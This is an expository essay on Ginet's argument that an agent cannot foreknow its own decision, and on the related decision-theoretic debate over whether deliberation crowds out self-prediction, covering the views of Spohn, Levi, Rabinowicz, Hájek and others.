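# Ginet's argument that an agent cannot know its decision before making it

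## What did Ginet argue in 1962, and does the argument work?

Deliberation, or reasoning about what to do, aims at a decision, whereas reasoning about what one *will* do aims at a belief. Many philosophers have thought that someone who is still choosing between two acts cannot already know which of them they will choose. The philosopher Carl Ginet defended a claim of this kind in his 1962 paper *Can the Will Be Caused?* and concluded from it that decisions have no causes. Decision theorists, who study rational choice with the mathematics of probability, later argued over a closely related claim, which one of them, Isaac Levi, summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

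Ginet's argument about free will opposes determinism, the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human decisions. The worry is that this leaves nobody a real choice. Ginet appealed to a limit on what a person can know, rather than to the feeling of being free, as opponents of determinism often do. *Self-Prediction* (Oldenquist 1967) explains what would follow if he were right. Some actions happen only if the agent decides on them, so any set of causes sufficient for such an action must include the decision. If the decision has no causes, then nothing that existed before it was enough to bring the action about, and determinism is false of that action.

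### The argument

Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, quotes Ginet's two premises. In slightly plainer words, and with the conclusion added, the argument is:

1. It is conceptually impossible for a person to know what they will decide before they decide it.
2. If it were conceptually possible for a decision to have a cause, it would be conceptually possible for a person to know what they will decide before they decide it.
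3. So it is conceptually impossible for a decision to have a cause.

Something is conceptually impossible when the concepts themselves rule it out, as they rule out a married bachelor. The ignorance premise (1) is that it is conceptually impossible for someone to foreknow their own decision. The predictability premise (2) is that if it is conceptually possible for a decision to have a cause, it is also conceptually possible for someone to foreknow their own decision. It follows that it is conceptually impossible for a decision to have a cause. This reasoning is valid, so whether the argument works depends on whether both premises are true.

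According to Kapitan's *Can God Make up His Mind?* (1984), Ginet supports the ignorance premise by arguing that deciding takes a person from uncertainty "into a kind of knowledge". Someone who already knows what they will decide has no such uncertainty, so they cannot then decide. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart had defended a similar thesis in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). Oldenquist presents the shared idea as a dilemma. Suppose Anna thinks she knows what she will try to do tomorrow. She then has nothing left to decide, because either she has already made up her mind or she believes that what she tries to do is not up to her.

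Oldenquist points out that deciding does not tell Anna what will happen, since she may falter, change her mind or die overnight. She learns only that she has made that decision. But an agent learns this from any decision, however she reached it, and it is hard to see why Anna could not have had good evidence beforehand that she would make the decision she did.

The predictability premise rests on the common idea that if earlier conditions are enough to produce an event, someone who knew those conditions and the relevant laws could predict it. There seems to be no reason why the decider could not be that person. Richard Taylor pushed the idea furthest in *Deliberation and Foreknowledge* (1964), which Sorensen discusses alongside Ginet. Taylor argued that if anybody knew what a man was going to decide, they could tell him, and he could then no longer deliberate about it. He concluded that not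 even God could have this knowledge.

### Can a person foreknow a decision?

J. Canfield replied to Ginet in 1962, J. W. R. Cox and Keith Lehrer in 1963, and Michael Stocker in 1968. Kapitan, who lists all of these critics except Lehrer, judges the objections to Ginet's claim "mostly inconclusive". Some show only that people know how they would decide if certain conditions held. Others show that people can know one another's decisions in advance, which Ginet never denied, since the ignorance premise concerns only what people know about their own decisions.

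Philip Quinn produced a harder example in a dispute about whether an all-knowing God could decide anything. In it, Smith knows that if White invites him tomorrow morning to a concert, he will decide to go. Smith then learns that White will invite him. He infers that he will decide tomorrow to go, so he seems to know his decision a day before he makes it.

Kapitan replies by asking how Smith knows that he would accept. People usually know such things about themselves because they already have a conditional intention: Smith means to go if White asks. When he hears that White is going to ask, he can derive a plain intention to go, and he has then made up his mind. Tomorrow he will only *rehearse* the decision, meaning that he will call it to mind, not *form* it. Kapitan gives the example of someone who decides at night to go swimming at nine and thinks of it again on waking. That person has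 made up their mind only once, the night before.

This deals with Smith's case if his knowledge comes from his intentions, but it could have another source. He might have noticed that he accepts every invitation White makes, usually after vowing to stay at home. Kapitan says only that the conditional knowledge rests on an intention in most cases, if not all. Ginet needs this to be true in every case, because one coherent exception is enough to refute a claim of conceptual impossibility.

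Stocker's example looks more like an exception. A man engaged to be married hates winter sports, but his fiancée loves to ski, and he knows that over the coming months his tastes and values will drift towards hers. So he knows that he will decide to go skiing next winter. Kapitan calls the example promising but raises three doubts. The man may not really know that his motives will change. He may already intend to ski, since he is eager to please. And next winter he may merely find himself with an intention rather than choose among competing options. The second doubt is the least convincing, because the considerations that will move him next winter do not move him now. On the first, people do sometimes know how marriage or parenthood will change them, unless knowledge requires ruling out every possible surprise.

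Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, designs cases to address the reply "you have already decided". In one of them, a close friend tells a woman that she will adopt a certain child. The woman trusts her friend's judgment of her and says, "Yes, I know I will". But the decision is complicated and momentous, and she has not yet made it. She does not yet see the reasons for adopting as her friend predicts she will. While she works towards the decision, she need not set the prediction aside. If anything, she grows more confident in it, because her friend turns out to know her so well.

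A more fanciful case blocks Kapitan's reply completely. A man pays neuroscientists to put a chip in his brain that ensures he will decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning he decides to stay on the couch with his coffee, though he still trusts the scientists to change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks he may as well go, and goes. He cannot have been repeating an earlier decision to walk, because his latest decision was to stay.

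Ginet could fairly object that the chip case assumes a caused decision, which he meant to prove impossible. The adoption case avoids this objection because it relies only on testimony, and people often form beliefs about themselves from testimony.

Both cases rely on a distinction between two questions. "Will I adopt the child?" is a question anyone could ask about the woman and answer with evidence. "Shall I adopt the child?" is a question only she can settle, by weighing considerations for and against adopting. Answering one does not answer the other, so she can know what she will do and still have the decision to make. Hieronymi also distinguishes certainty from fatalism. A genetic condition may give someone a 30 percent chance of a terminal illness, an uncertain outcome that none of their decisions can alter. The woman, by contrast, is certain that she will adopt, but whether she does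 depends entirely on her decision. Anna can therefore avoid the dilemma above, because she might know what she will do before she has decided and still regard it as up to her.

A defender of Ginet will answer that nobody can deliberate without regarding the future as open. Hieronymi agrees that someone making a decision must take the outcome to depend on it, but denies that anything more is needed. For example, someone settling whether two times two is four rejects the answer "no" without having to imagine a world in which it isn't four. I think this is right about deciding, but it is less obviously right about prolonged deliberation, in which people seem to weigh each option as something they might really do.

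Kapitan also doubts the ignorance premise, but for a different reason. People know many things they are not thinking about, and do not always know that they know them. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, gives the example of Mr. Hawkins, who at 10 a.m. decides to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44, no longer thinking about this plan, he starts to deliberate about whether to play golf or go bowling at three. A minute later he readily accepts the reminder, which suggests that he had kept both the intention and the belief all along. The case is a counterexample to the simple rule that nobody deliberates about what they already believe they will do, but not strictly to Ginet's argument, since Hawkins made his decision in the morning.

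The evidence for Ginet's premise also supports only a weaker claim. Kapitan imagines a hiker at a fork in the path who, when asked which way he will go, says he can't tell because he has not made up his mind. His answer shows how his situation looks to him, but it does not rule out a belief about his choice that he isn't attending to. In 1984 Kapitan therefore proposed the more modest condition that a person who takes an act to be open to them believes they have not yet decided whether to do it. The 1986 paper adds that they also take themselves to have no belief yet about whether they will do it. The woman in the adoption case meets the 1984 condition but fails the later one, since she is well aware of what she believes. Kapitan concedes that a person might conceivably predict an act before deciding on it, so the 1984 condition is safer.

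Neither condition conflicts with determinism. In Kapitan's example, Nadia is choosing among 32 flavors of ice cream. She believes an astrologer who tells her that the stars have already ruled out her choosing one of them, but doesn't say which. She can still deliberate sensibly, because as far as she can tell, each flavor is available. Someone who believes that causes have already settled their whole choice can also deliberate sensibly, as long as they don't know what that choice will be.

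### Would a decision with causes be foreknowable?

Even if the ignorance premise is true, Ginet still has to show that causes would make decisions knowable to the people who make them. In a passage that Sorensen quotes, he anticipated the objection that the decider could not know some sets of causes in advance, because certain desires and beliefs might produce a decision only while the person was unaware of some of them. Ginet granted that such a set could be a cause, but he thought that nobody could rule out a set merely because it did not depend on such unawareness. So if decisions can have causes at all, some of the possible causes would be ones the decider could know about in advance.

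Sorensen answers that the ignorance premise is a reason for dismissing them. If nobody can know their own decision before making it, then no possible set of causes both produces a decision and lets the decider foresee it. The causes would always have to include the decider's ignorance or guarantee it. This is not mysterious, because surprises also require ignorance and have ordinary causes. A guest cannot be surprised by a party she fully expected, and one cause of a guest's surprise is that nobody told her about the party.

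Sorensen calls the general phenomenon an "epistemic blindspot", a consistent proposition that a particular person cannot know at a particular time. (More exactly, the person cannot know it while also knowing everything that follows logically from what they know.) One example is the proposition that John was adopted and will never know it. If John knew this, he would know that he was adopted. But whatever a person knows is true, so it would also be true that he never knows he was adopted, which is a contradiction. John therefore cannot know the proposition, although it may well be true and his mother may know it. Other blindspots are temporary. At nineteen, John can know that he first learned of his adoption on his eighteenth birthday, but he could not have known this at sixteen.

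Taylor's argument fails because he assumed that anyone who knows what a man will decide can share that knowledge with him. John's mother knows that John was adopted and will never know it, but she cannot share this knowledge with him, because telling him would make it false.

The comparison is limited because logic alone yields the contradiction in John's case, while a decision yields one only if deciding requires prior ignorance, which is what Ginet set out to establish. Sorensen accepts a weaker version of Ginet's claim, that a person cannot know their decision *immediately* before making it. This version allows for Smith and the man with the skiing fiancée, who can foresee a decision well in advance but lose that foresight just before making it. It still rules out the man on the couch, whose confidence lasts until 7:30.

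Still, blindspots seriously weaken Ginet's argument. If agents cannot know their own decisions in advance, the predictability premise is true only if decisions cannot have causes, which is the argument's conclusion. The premise therefore needs independent support. Its only support was the general idea that anybody could in principle foresee an event that has causes, and blindspots are exceptions to that idea.

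Oldenquist and David Gauthier made a different argument against the predictability premise, based on a regress. Suppose circumstances C are enough to make Anna decide on D, and she predicts that she will. Her prediction is a new fact that might lead her to decide against D, so she must first check that C and the prediction together would not have that effect. The result of that check is another new fact that might affect her decision, so she must check again, and so on without end. On this view, Anna can never complete a scientific prediction of her own decision, whatever its causes. This argument seems to me weaker than Sorensen's objection. As Oldenquist notes, the regress does not prevent astronomers from predicting a supernova, because they know that their thoughts have no effect on stars. If Anna likewise knew, as a general fact, that no thought about the prediction would change her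 decision, she could skip the checks.

### Knowledge, belief and certainty

Later writers mostly dropped Ginet's conclusion about causes and kept the ignorance premise, which they restated in terms of credence. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. An option is an act that the agent takes to be open in the choice they now face. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two theses:

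- **Weak thesis:** an agent facing a choice does not give any of the options a probability of 0 or 1.
- **Strong thesis:** an agent facing a choice does not give the options any probabilities at all.

Rabinowicz counts Ginet among the supporters of the weak thesis, along with David Pears, Alvin Goldman, Richard Jeffrey and others. He notes that the thesis has several versions. In some, the agent cannot be certain which option it will choose; in others, it cannot know this; and in others, it cannot have any belief about it.

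The claims that deliberation excludes certainty, belief, or knowledge about what one will decide are different. Take a woman who is considering a job offer and has a credence of 0.95 that she will accept. If deliberation excludes only certainty, she can still deliberate. If it excludes belief, and 0.95 is high enough to count as believing, she cannot. If it excludes only knowledge, the answer depends on facts outside her state of mind, because she can deliberate however confident she is if her belief is false or poorly grounded. The claim about belief is the strongest of the three, assuming that knowledge and certainty both involve belief. The claims about knowledge and certainty do not imply each other, since people can be certain of falsehoods, and most people would say they know where they parked the car without being willing to stake everything on it.

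The difference matters because Ginet bases a claim about knowledge on the idea that deciding starts from uncertainty. If a person can know something without being quite certain of it, the woman might know that she will accept the job and still have some uncertainty for her decision to remove. Ginet's idea therefore supports the weak thesis better than it supports his own premise.

Ginet's claim also covers a longer time than the weak thesis. He denied that a person can know a decision at any time before making it, while the weak thesis concerns only the options of a choice the agent now faces. The cases of Smith and the man with the skiing fiancée are therefore a problem for Ginet's claim but not for the weak thesis. Hieronymi's adoption case does contradict the weak thesis if the woman in it really is certain while she is still making up her mind.

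The strong thesis goes much further. It rules out even the credence of 0.95, although, as Rabinowicz points out, it allows conditional probabilities, such as how likely the woman is to accept *given* a higher salary. Ginet's picture of deciding doesn't support this thesis, because he thought a decider starts out uncertain, and credences between 0 and 1 are measures of uncertainty. Wolfgang Spohn and Levi, the main defenders of the strong thesis, had to use other arguments, which they took from betting.

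## Can a deliberator have probabilities for its own options?

Ginet's argument leaves room for credences between 0 and 1, so concluding that an agent has no probabilities for its own options also requires a view about what credences are. Spohn and Levi started from the view that people's credences show in the bets they would accept, and they argued that bets on one's own options reveal no credences.

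Spohn (1977) compares mathematical models of rational choice in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*. He requires an adequate model to contain no probabilities for the acts the decision maker is choosing among, and he expects almost everyone to find such probabilities absurd. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, credits Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him to the same conclusion. Neither paper cites Ginet.

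### Measuring belief with bets

Suppose Anna can buy a bet that costs 90 and pays 200 if it rains tomorrow. If she is equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price, it is fair for her. Her betting rate for rain is then the price divided by the prize, 90/200, or 0.45.

The reason for treating this number as her credence is a short calculation. Let P be her credence in rain, C the price and S the prize. If it rains she gains S − C, and if it stays dry she loses C, so her expected gain from buying is

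P(S − C) − (1 − P)C = PS − C.

The expected gain is zero exactly when P = C/S. If she goes by expected gain, she will be indifferent between buying and selling when the betting rate equals her credence. The method requires the rate to be the same for large and small prizes. This fails for large sums of money, because an extra 100 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Theorists therefore count prices and prizes in utility, a measure of how much something is worth to the person.

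### Spohn's argument

Now suppose someone offers Anna a bet on her own choice. This morning she can take the bus to work or cycle, cycling is worth 4 units less to her, and the bet is that she will cycle. According to Spohn, whether she accepts depends only on the net gain, S − C. She will take the bet and cycle if the gain is large enough to make cycling the better choice, and otherwise she will refuse the bet.

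In Rabinowicz's example, Anna loses 4 units by cycling. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she cycles brings a gain of 5, which more than makes up for that loss. She turns down a bet that costs 4 and pays 6, because it brings a gain of only 2. Yet the price is two thirds of the prize in both cases. A bet that costs 100 and pays 105 is just as attractive as the first one, although its price is about 95 percent of its prize. A betting rate should be the ratio of price to prize at which bets stop being worth buying, and there is no such ratio here. So Anna has no betting rate for cycling, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence either.

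Spohn gave an everyday version in 1978. He would watch a certain film if someone offered him 30 marks but not if they offered 5, no matter how much he would owe for failing to watch it. Ledwig, in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, objects that the possible loss does matter. If missing the film would cost 10,000 marks, a person of modest means would refuse the 30 marks, because something could always keep them from the cinema. Spohn can answer that his principle concerns acts that a model treats as completely under the decision maker's control, and such a model ignores these hindrances.

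That answer does not meet Rabinowicz's objection. Anna may be sure that she would cycle if she decided to, and still doubt that she would decide to. Taking a bet on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. She can safely ignore the price only if she is certain that, after betting, she will do whatever is then best for her. But if she is that certain of her rationality, then even when nobody offers her a bet, she can work out that she will take the bus. That contradicts the weak thesis, on which an agent facing a choice is not certain which option it will take. Spohn can hardly rely on such certainty, because the strong thesis implies the weak one. An agent with no probabilities for its options has no probabilities of 0 or 1 for them.

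Rabinowicz repairs the argument by weakening the assumption. Anna need only think it *likely* that she would cycle after taking a sufficiently generous bet. Before anyone offers her such a bet, she thinks she probably won't cycle. When she hears the offer, she thinks she will probably accept it and then cycle, so her credence in cycling goes up. Her betting rate is a disposition to respond to offers, so it cannot measure a credence that changes as soon as she receives one.

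### Bets on future acts

Rabinowicz then argues that the repaired argument proves too much. Suppose the bet is about whether Anna will cycle on a certain day next month. A large enough prize would give her a reason to cycle that day, so offering this bet would also raise her credence that she will. By the same reasoning, she has no credence for anything she will choose to do in the future, a conclusion that Levi rejects.

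The same result follows from arithmetic. If Anna can take the bet today, taking it is one of her present options, and the strong thesis says she has no credence for it. But suppose her credence that she will cycle next month is 0.4, and that it is 0.8 given that she takes the bet and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Then her credence that she will take the bet has to be (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or one third. To avoid having that credence, she must give up her credence of 0.4 that she will cycle. Spohn accepts the general principle that a model without probabilities for acts must also leave out unconditional probabilities for any event that depends on those acts.

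One way to defend credences about future acts is to suppose that Anna forgets the bet as soon as she makes it and is reminded of it only after the day in question. A forgotten bet gives her no reason to cycle, so the offer leaves her credence unchanged, and the price she would accept measures that credence.

A defender of the strong thesis can argue that forgetting would not work as well for her choice this morning, because she settles the bet and the act at the same moment and has no time to forget. The defender can add that measuring belief with bets always involves some fiction. Even a bet on rain requires imagining a bookmaker who has no private information about the weather. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, are more critical of the forgotten bet. They argue that the more outlandish the fiction, the harder it is to believe that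 bets explain what credences are.

### Levi's argument

Levi's argument begins with the case where Anna settles the bet and the act together, so that she has one choice among four combinations. Suppose taking the bus is worth 10 to her and cycling is worth 6. The bet is now on the *better* act, taking the bus, with a prize of 20 and a price C of at most 20.

| Combination | Worth to Anna |
|---|---|
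| Take the bet and take the bus | 10 + (20 − C) |
| Refuse the bet and take the bus | 10 |
| Take the bet and cycle | 6 − C |
| Refuse the bet and cycle | 6 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Since C is at most 20, taking the bet and the bus is worth at least 10, and no other combination is worth more.
2. This is true even when C is 20 and Anna pays 20 to win 20. At any higher price, she would do better to take the bus without the bet.
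3. So the highest price she would pay equals the prize, and her betting rate for the bus is 20/20, or 1.
4. If credences are betting rates, her credence that she will take the bus is 1, and her credence that she will cycle is 0.
5. According to the weak thesis, an act that she is certain she won't do is not an option for her. So cycling was never an option.

The same reasoning would eliminate the worse acts in every choice before any rule of rational choice could reject them, so the rules would never exclude anything. But people use these rules to police their own choices, which they can do only if the rules forbid some of their options. Levi therefore keeps the weak thesis and gives up credences for options.

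In 2007 Levi stressed that his argument does not show such credences to be contradictory. The argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, and someone could consistently accept that rules of choice never exclude any option. He thinks accepting that would be "death to any non trivial account of rational choice".

Levi also corrected the weak thesis, which Rabinowicz had stated as a ban on probabilities of 0 and 1. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads fails to settle at one half is 0, but the failure is still possible. So a probability of 0 is not the same as certainty that something won't happen. In Levi's version, every option must be a "serious possibility", meaning it is consistent with everything the agent fully believes.

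The correction leaves a small gap in his argument, because a credence of 0 in cycling no longer shows that Anna has ruled it out. Levi tries to close it by pointing out that she would pay the full prize, not an infinitesimal amount less, for a bet that she will take the bus. This matters little, because the gap mainly affects choices among infinitely many acts, which Rabinowicz had already set aside.

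### The package and its parts

Rabinowicz denies that Anna's betting rate can be inferred from what she would pay for the bet *together with* the bus ride. Suppose her credence that she will take the bus is 0.9. If a bet costs 20 and pays 20 if she takes the bus, she cannot make any money and has a one in ten chance of losing 20, so her expected loss is 2. The bet is bad on its own, and it does no harm in Levi's combination only because the combination includes taking the bus.

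He compares her with a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, and would rather do both than only swerve. But a motorist who has any doubt about swerving should not accelerate, so someone can be willing to take a package without being willing to take each part of it.

Levi replies that Anna cannot have such doubt. If the combination of bet and bus is one of her options, she must be certain that she will carry it out if she chooses it. He can make sense of the bet "on its own" only in a situation where she does not control how she travels and is merely predicting it. He agrees that she can have credences in that situation, but she is not deliberating in it, so deliberation does not prevent her from predicting. He also denies that she has the same betting rate for an act in every situation where she is offered a bet on it.

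Levi is right that if Anna chooses the bet and the bus together, she runs no risk in paying 20. But she cannot infer *which* combination she will choose from her certainty that she will carry out whatever she chooses, and a credence about her choice would measure how confident she is that she will choose a given combination. Her willingness to pay 20 shows that she prefers the bus, but not how confident she is that she will take it. Levi himself writes that a betting rate in this situation would not reveal a degree of belief about what the agent will do.

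The trouble with Levi's third step is plainer when Anna can also sell the bet. She would buy the bet on the bus at any price up to 20. She would also sell it at any price above 4, because she could then cycle, give up 4 units of value and keep the price. Every price between 4 and 20 is therefore fair, and the corresponding rates run from 0.2 to 1. Rabinowicz and Eriksson make the general point that acts under a person's control allow too many fair bets to have a single betting rate. Levi gets a rate of 1 by considering only the highest price at which she would buy. A defender of the strong thesis can still welcome the result, since if credences are betting rates, Anna has no definite credence.

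Equally good options are a further problem for Levi. Rabinowicz points out that if the bus and cycling were worth the same to Anna, the reasoning about combinations would give each a rate of 1, which is absurd. Levi answers that no rational person would pay the full prize for bets on both acts, and that only the bet that Anna will choose *one* of the best acts has a rate of 1. But in Rabinowicz's example Anna takes only one of the two bets. Paying the full prize for either bet is harmless if she then does the act she has bet on, and Levi does not explain why this harmlessness matters when one act is better but not when they are equally good.

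### Credences without betting rates

Rabinowicz concedes that if every credence is a betting rate, deliberating agents have no credences for their options. He concludes that not every credence is a betting rate. Betting is only one way people act on their beliefs, and a bet measures a belief poorly when offering the bet would change the belief.

Betting is a poor way to measure belief in many cases that have nothing to do with deliberation. Rabinowicz and Eriksson borrow the philosopher Alan Hájek's example of a man who is fairly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he bet on it, he might lie awake trying to win. He would be foolish to bet at the rate that matches his present confidence, but nobody would infer that he has no opinion about whether he will sleep. Frank Ramsey, who based his theory of credence on bets, had noticed the difficulty by 1926 and compared it to measuring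 an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs it. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, likewise blames Levi's conclusion on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think this reply settles less than it seems to. In Ramsey's theory, a credence is a disposition to choose some bets over others. A bet on Anna's present choice adds a reward to one of her options, so her response to it can reveal only what she prefers. The theory therefore doesn't allow her a credence about that choice. Liu and Price grant that one could extend the theory, for instance by counting the forecasts of an assistant on her phone as part of her state of mind. They think the disagreement is largely about what to call a credence. The sleeper example gives some reason to prefer Rabinowicz's usage, because it is natural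 to say that the sleeper has a definite degree of confidence even though a bet would disturb it.

Rabinowicz also looks for a betting arrangement that would not change the agent's motives. In what he calls a "betting commitment", Anna agrees to a price and a prize for a bet that she will take the bus, and promises to buy or sell it, whichever the other party demands. She does not yet know which it will be, so she cannot tell whether taking the bus will win or lose her money.

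Buying the bet has an expected value of PS − C, and selling it has an expected value of C − PS. If a fair coin decided which side she took, these would cancel out at every price, and we could not infer her credence from her willingness to accept. Rabinowicz therefore supposes that she has no definite probability for being the buyer. He combines this with a cautious rule that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982, under which she chooses the option with the best expected value in the worst case. If her credence in taking the bus is 0.7 and the prize is 20, she will accept only a price of 14, because at that price she expects no loss on either side. At 12 she would expect to lose 2 as the seller, and at 16 she would expect to lose 2 as the buyer. Dividing the price she accepts by the prize therefore gives her credence.

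The result depends on the rule Anna uses. Under Levi's own rule for such choices, she should refuse the commitment, because it can lose her money and refusing it cannot. The cautious rule creates a difficulty too, if she also uses it to decide how to travel. At a price of 14, she stands to lose at most 6 if she takes the bus but 14 if she cycles, so the commitment gives her a new reason to take the bus. Rabinowicz meant the arrangement to avoid this kind of interference.

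Rabinowicz and Eriksson later added that someone who offers Anna a bet, and tells her which side she must take only after she accepts, may know more than she does. If so, she would be unwise to accept even at the price that matches her credence. Rabinowicz had already admitted in 2002 that people are rarely completely uncertain about which side they will have to take, and that any hint would give them a motive to do the act or avoid it. He did not expect betting commitments to reveal people's credences in practice, but he maintained that people could still have credences for their options.

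## Does a forecast of one's own choice help or harm deliberation?

Even if people can have credences for their options, those credences have no obvious use. Spohn turned this doubt into a separate argument for the strong thesis, which Rabinowicz quotes. When Anna compares taking the bus with cycling, she asks what each would lead to and how much she would like the result, not how likely she is to cycle. In Spohn's words, a decision maker "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". Her credence in cycling would affect neither her choice nor her preferences, and nobody could infer it from them, so Spohn concludes that a model of her decision should leave it out.

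Rabinowicz replies that a useless credence may still exist. Suppose that last night Anna was 80 percent confident that she would take the bus, because she nearly always does. When she starts to deliberate this morning, she learns nothing new about her habits, so she has no reason to drop this credence unless it is harmful. A defender of the strong thesis might say that the credence survives in a part of her mind that the decision-making part cannot access, but this barrier seems unnecessary if the credence is harmless. The philosopher Howard Sobel remarked to Rabinowicz that when someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we will do, we find that we had an opinion from the start.

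Rabinowicz also thinks such credences can be useful. If Anna thinks she is very unlikely to walk to work, and walking doesn't look attractive at first glance, she can spend her time comparing the bus and the bicycle. (This is risky because her low credence may reflect only habit, and an option she never considers will stay unlikely however good it is.) Finally, he argues that changing credences explain why some choices are unstable.

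Spohn answered that saving time and explaining instability are tasks for a theory of how people deliberate. He thinks that decision theory is not such a theory and that nobody has an adequate one. This is a fair answer about saving time, which concerns how Anna reaches a choice rather than which choice is best for her, but it is less convincing about instability.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example of an unstable choice in 1978. A man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. The man survives only if he chooses the other city. Whichever city he chooses, the probability that Death predicted it is 0.9.

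Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Damascus. Death is there if the man goes to Damascus and the prediction was right, or if he goes to Aleppo and the prediction was wrong. So the probability that Death is in Damascus is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

This is also the man's chance of surviving in Aleppo. His chance of surviving in Damascus is the remainder, 0.9 − 0.8p.

Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, uses these chances because traveling to a city does not change where Death is. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the general formula. For each way outcomes might depend on the act, the agent multiplies the act's value in that case by the case's unconditional probability, then adds up the results. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the total is the chance of survival.

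| Credence in going to Damascus (p) | Chance of survival in Damascus | Chance of survival in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the man leans towards Damascus, with p at 0.7, he is almost twice as likely to survive in Aleppo as in Damascus. So he begins to lean towards Aleppo, and p falls. Once p drops below 0.5, Damascus is the better choice and he leans back towards it.

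In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek describes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of this process. At each step, the agent calculates the value of every option and raises its credence that it will choose any option worth more than its present state of indecision. At p = 0.7, that state is worth 0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.66, or 0.436. Going to Aleppo is worth 0.66, so the man's credence that he will go there rises. If he adjusts in small enough steps, he settles at 0.5, where neither city is better. Frank Arntzenius treats a resting point like this as a "mixed decision" to do each act with a certain probability.

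The man still has to travel to one city, though, and as soon as he is sure which one, the other looks safer. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts this consequence. He thinks rationality requires only that agents choose the act with the highest causal expected value, given beliefs that reflect all their evidence about what their acts would cause. They can do so even when they are certain to regret whatever they do.

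The example is a problem for Spohn's argument even if we ignore the process of deliberation, because at any single moment the causal value of going to Damascus depends on p. If the man has no value for p, he also has no probability for Death being in Damascus, since each number determines the other, and so he cannot calculate the chances in the table. Evidential decision theory avoids this problem because it uses his chance of survival *given* each choice, which is 0.1 for both cities whatever p is. So whether an option's probability matters to the choice depends partly on which theory of choice is correct.

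### Hájek's case for credences

Hájek argues that the strong thesis also leaves awkward gaps in what people believe. Suppose someone is choosing between jobs at two universities when one of the deans raises the salary on offer by $10,000. This person would naturally seem more likely to accept that job than before, although they are still deciding. Under the strong thesis, they have no credence that could rise. As Spohn accepts, the thesis also rules out credences about events that depend on the choice. For example, while Hájek is deciding whether to go on holiday to Iraq, under the thesis he can't have a credence that his wife will worry about the trip.

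The credences would also have to vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends. This conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule that people should change their credences only in response to new evidence.

Several arguments for the strong thesis appeal to agency. Huw Price argued that people who are deliberating have no evidence, from their own point of view, about how they will choose. Hájek replies that they usually have more evidence than anyone else, because they know how they chose in the past and may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Jennie Louise discusses the worry that people who predict their own acts treat themselves as mere objects moved by outside forces. But we predict what our friends will do without denying that they are agents, and it is hard to see why predicting ourselves should be different.

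Hájek answers the betting arguments by agreeing with Rabinowicz that credences need not be betting rates. He also disputes Levi's claim that an agent with credences for its options would rule out every irrational option in advance. Someone can be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and people often deliberate to find this out.

Hájek also finds uses for these credences in game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, players base their acts on a signal, as drivers at a crossroads do with a traffic light. The usual account assumes that all the players know the probabilities of everyone's acts, including their own. Rabinowicz, who thinks that most of game theory could survive the strong thesis, admits that he doesn't know how to remove this assumption. A defender of the thesis might reply that players need these probabilities only before they see the signal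 and start to deliberate. The job offer is better evidence for Hájek because the probability changes while the person is still deciding.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, respond that gaps in belief are common. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 percent confident, but she has not settled on a new figure. Her credence is suspended while she updates it, and Liu and Price think the same happens to people's credences about an act while they deliberate. The comparison shows that gaps are not absurd. But Marple has new evidence to consider, while Anna may have none about what she will do, so Liu and Price need a further reason why deliberating should suspend Anna's credence.

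### Vavova's marathon

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova replies that Hájek defeats an implausible version of the thesis and overlooks a better one. In an example she borrows from Berislav Marušić, a woman is thinking about running a marathon, but she has kept only about 30 percent of her past resolutions to exercise. In a second version, she always keeps her resolutions, but places in the race are assigned by lottery and she has a 30 percent chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both versions. Vavova thinks the woman herself should view the two versions differently, because she can decide to keep training but cannot decide to win a lottery. Treating her own perseverance as a matter of luck is a mistake and may cause her to fail.

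In Vavova's version of the thesis, deliberation *complicates* prediction. People can have credences about whether they will succeed and should take them into account, but these credences do not bear on their thinking as they would if people were only forecasting. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may choose a method that is bound to fail, while a sensible smoker may respond to the same statistics by looking for support.

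Vavova suggests two ways to make this precise. The woman might be more confident of finishing her training than the statistics alone would justify, because finishing is up to her. Or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery. The first suggestion has a problem that Vavova does not resolve. The woman's earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she still broke most of them, so the 30 percent already reflects her control. The second is more plausible, because people can change in ways that lotteries don't.

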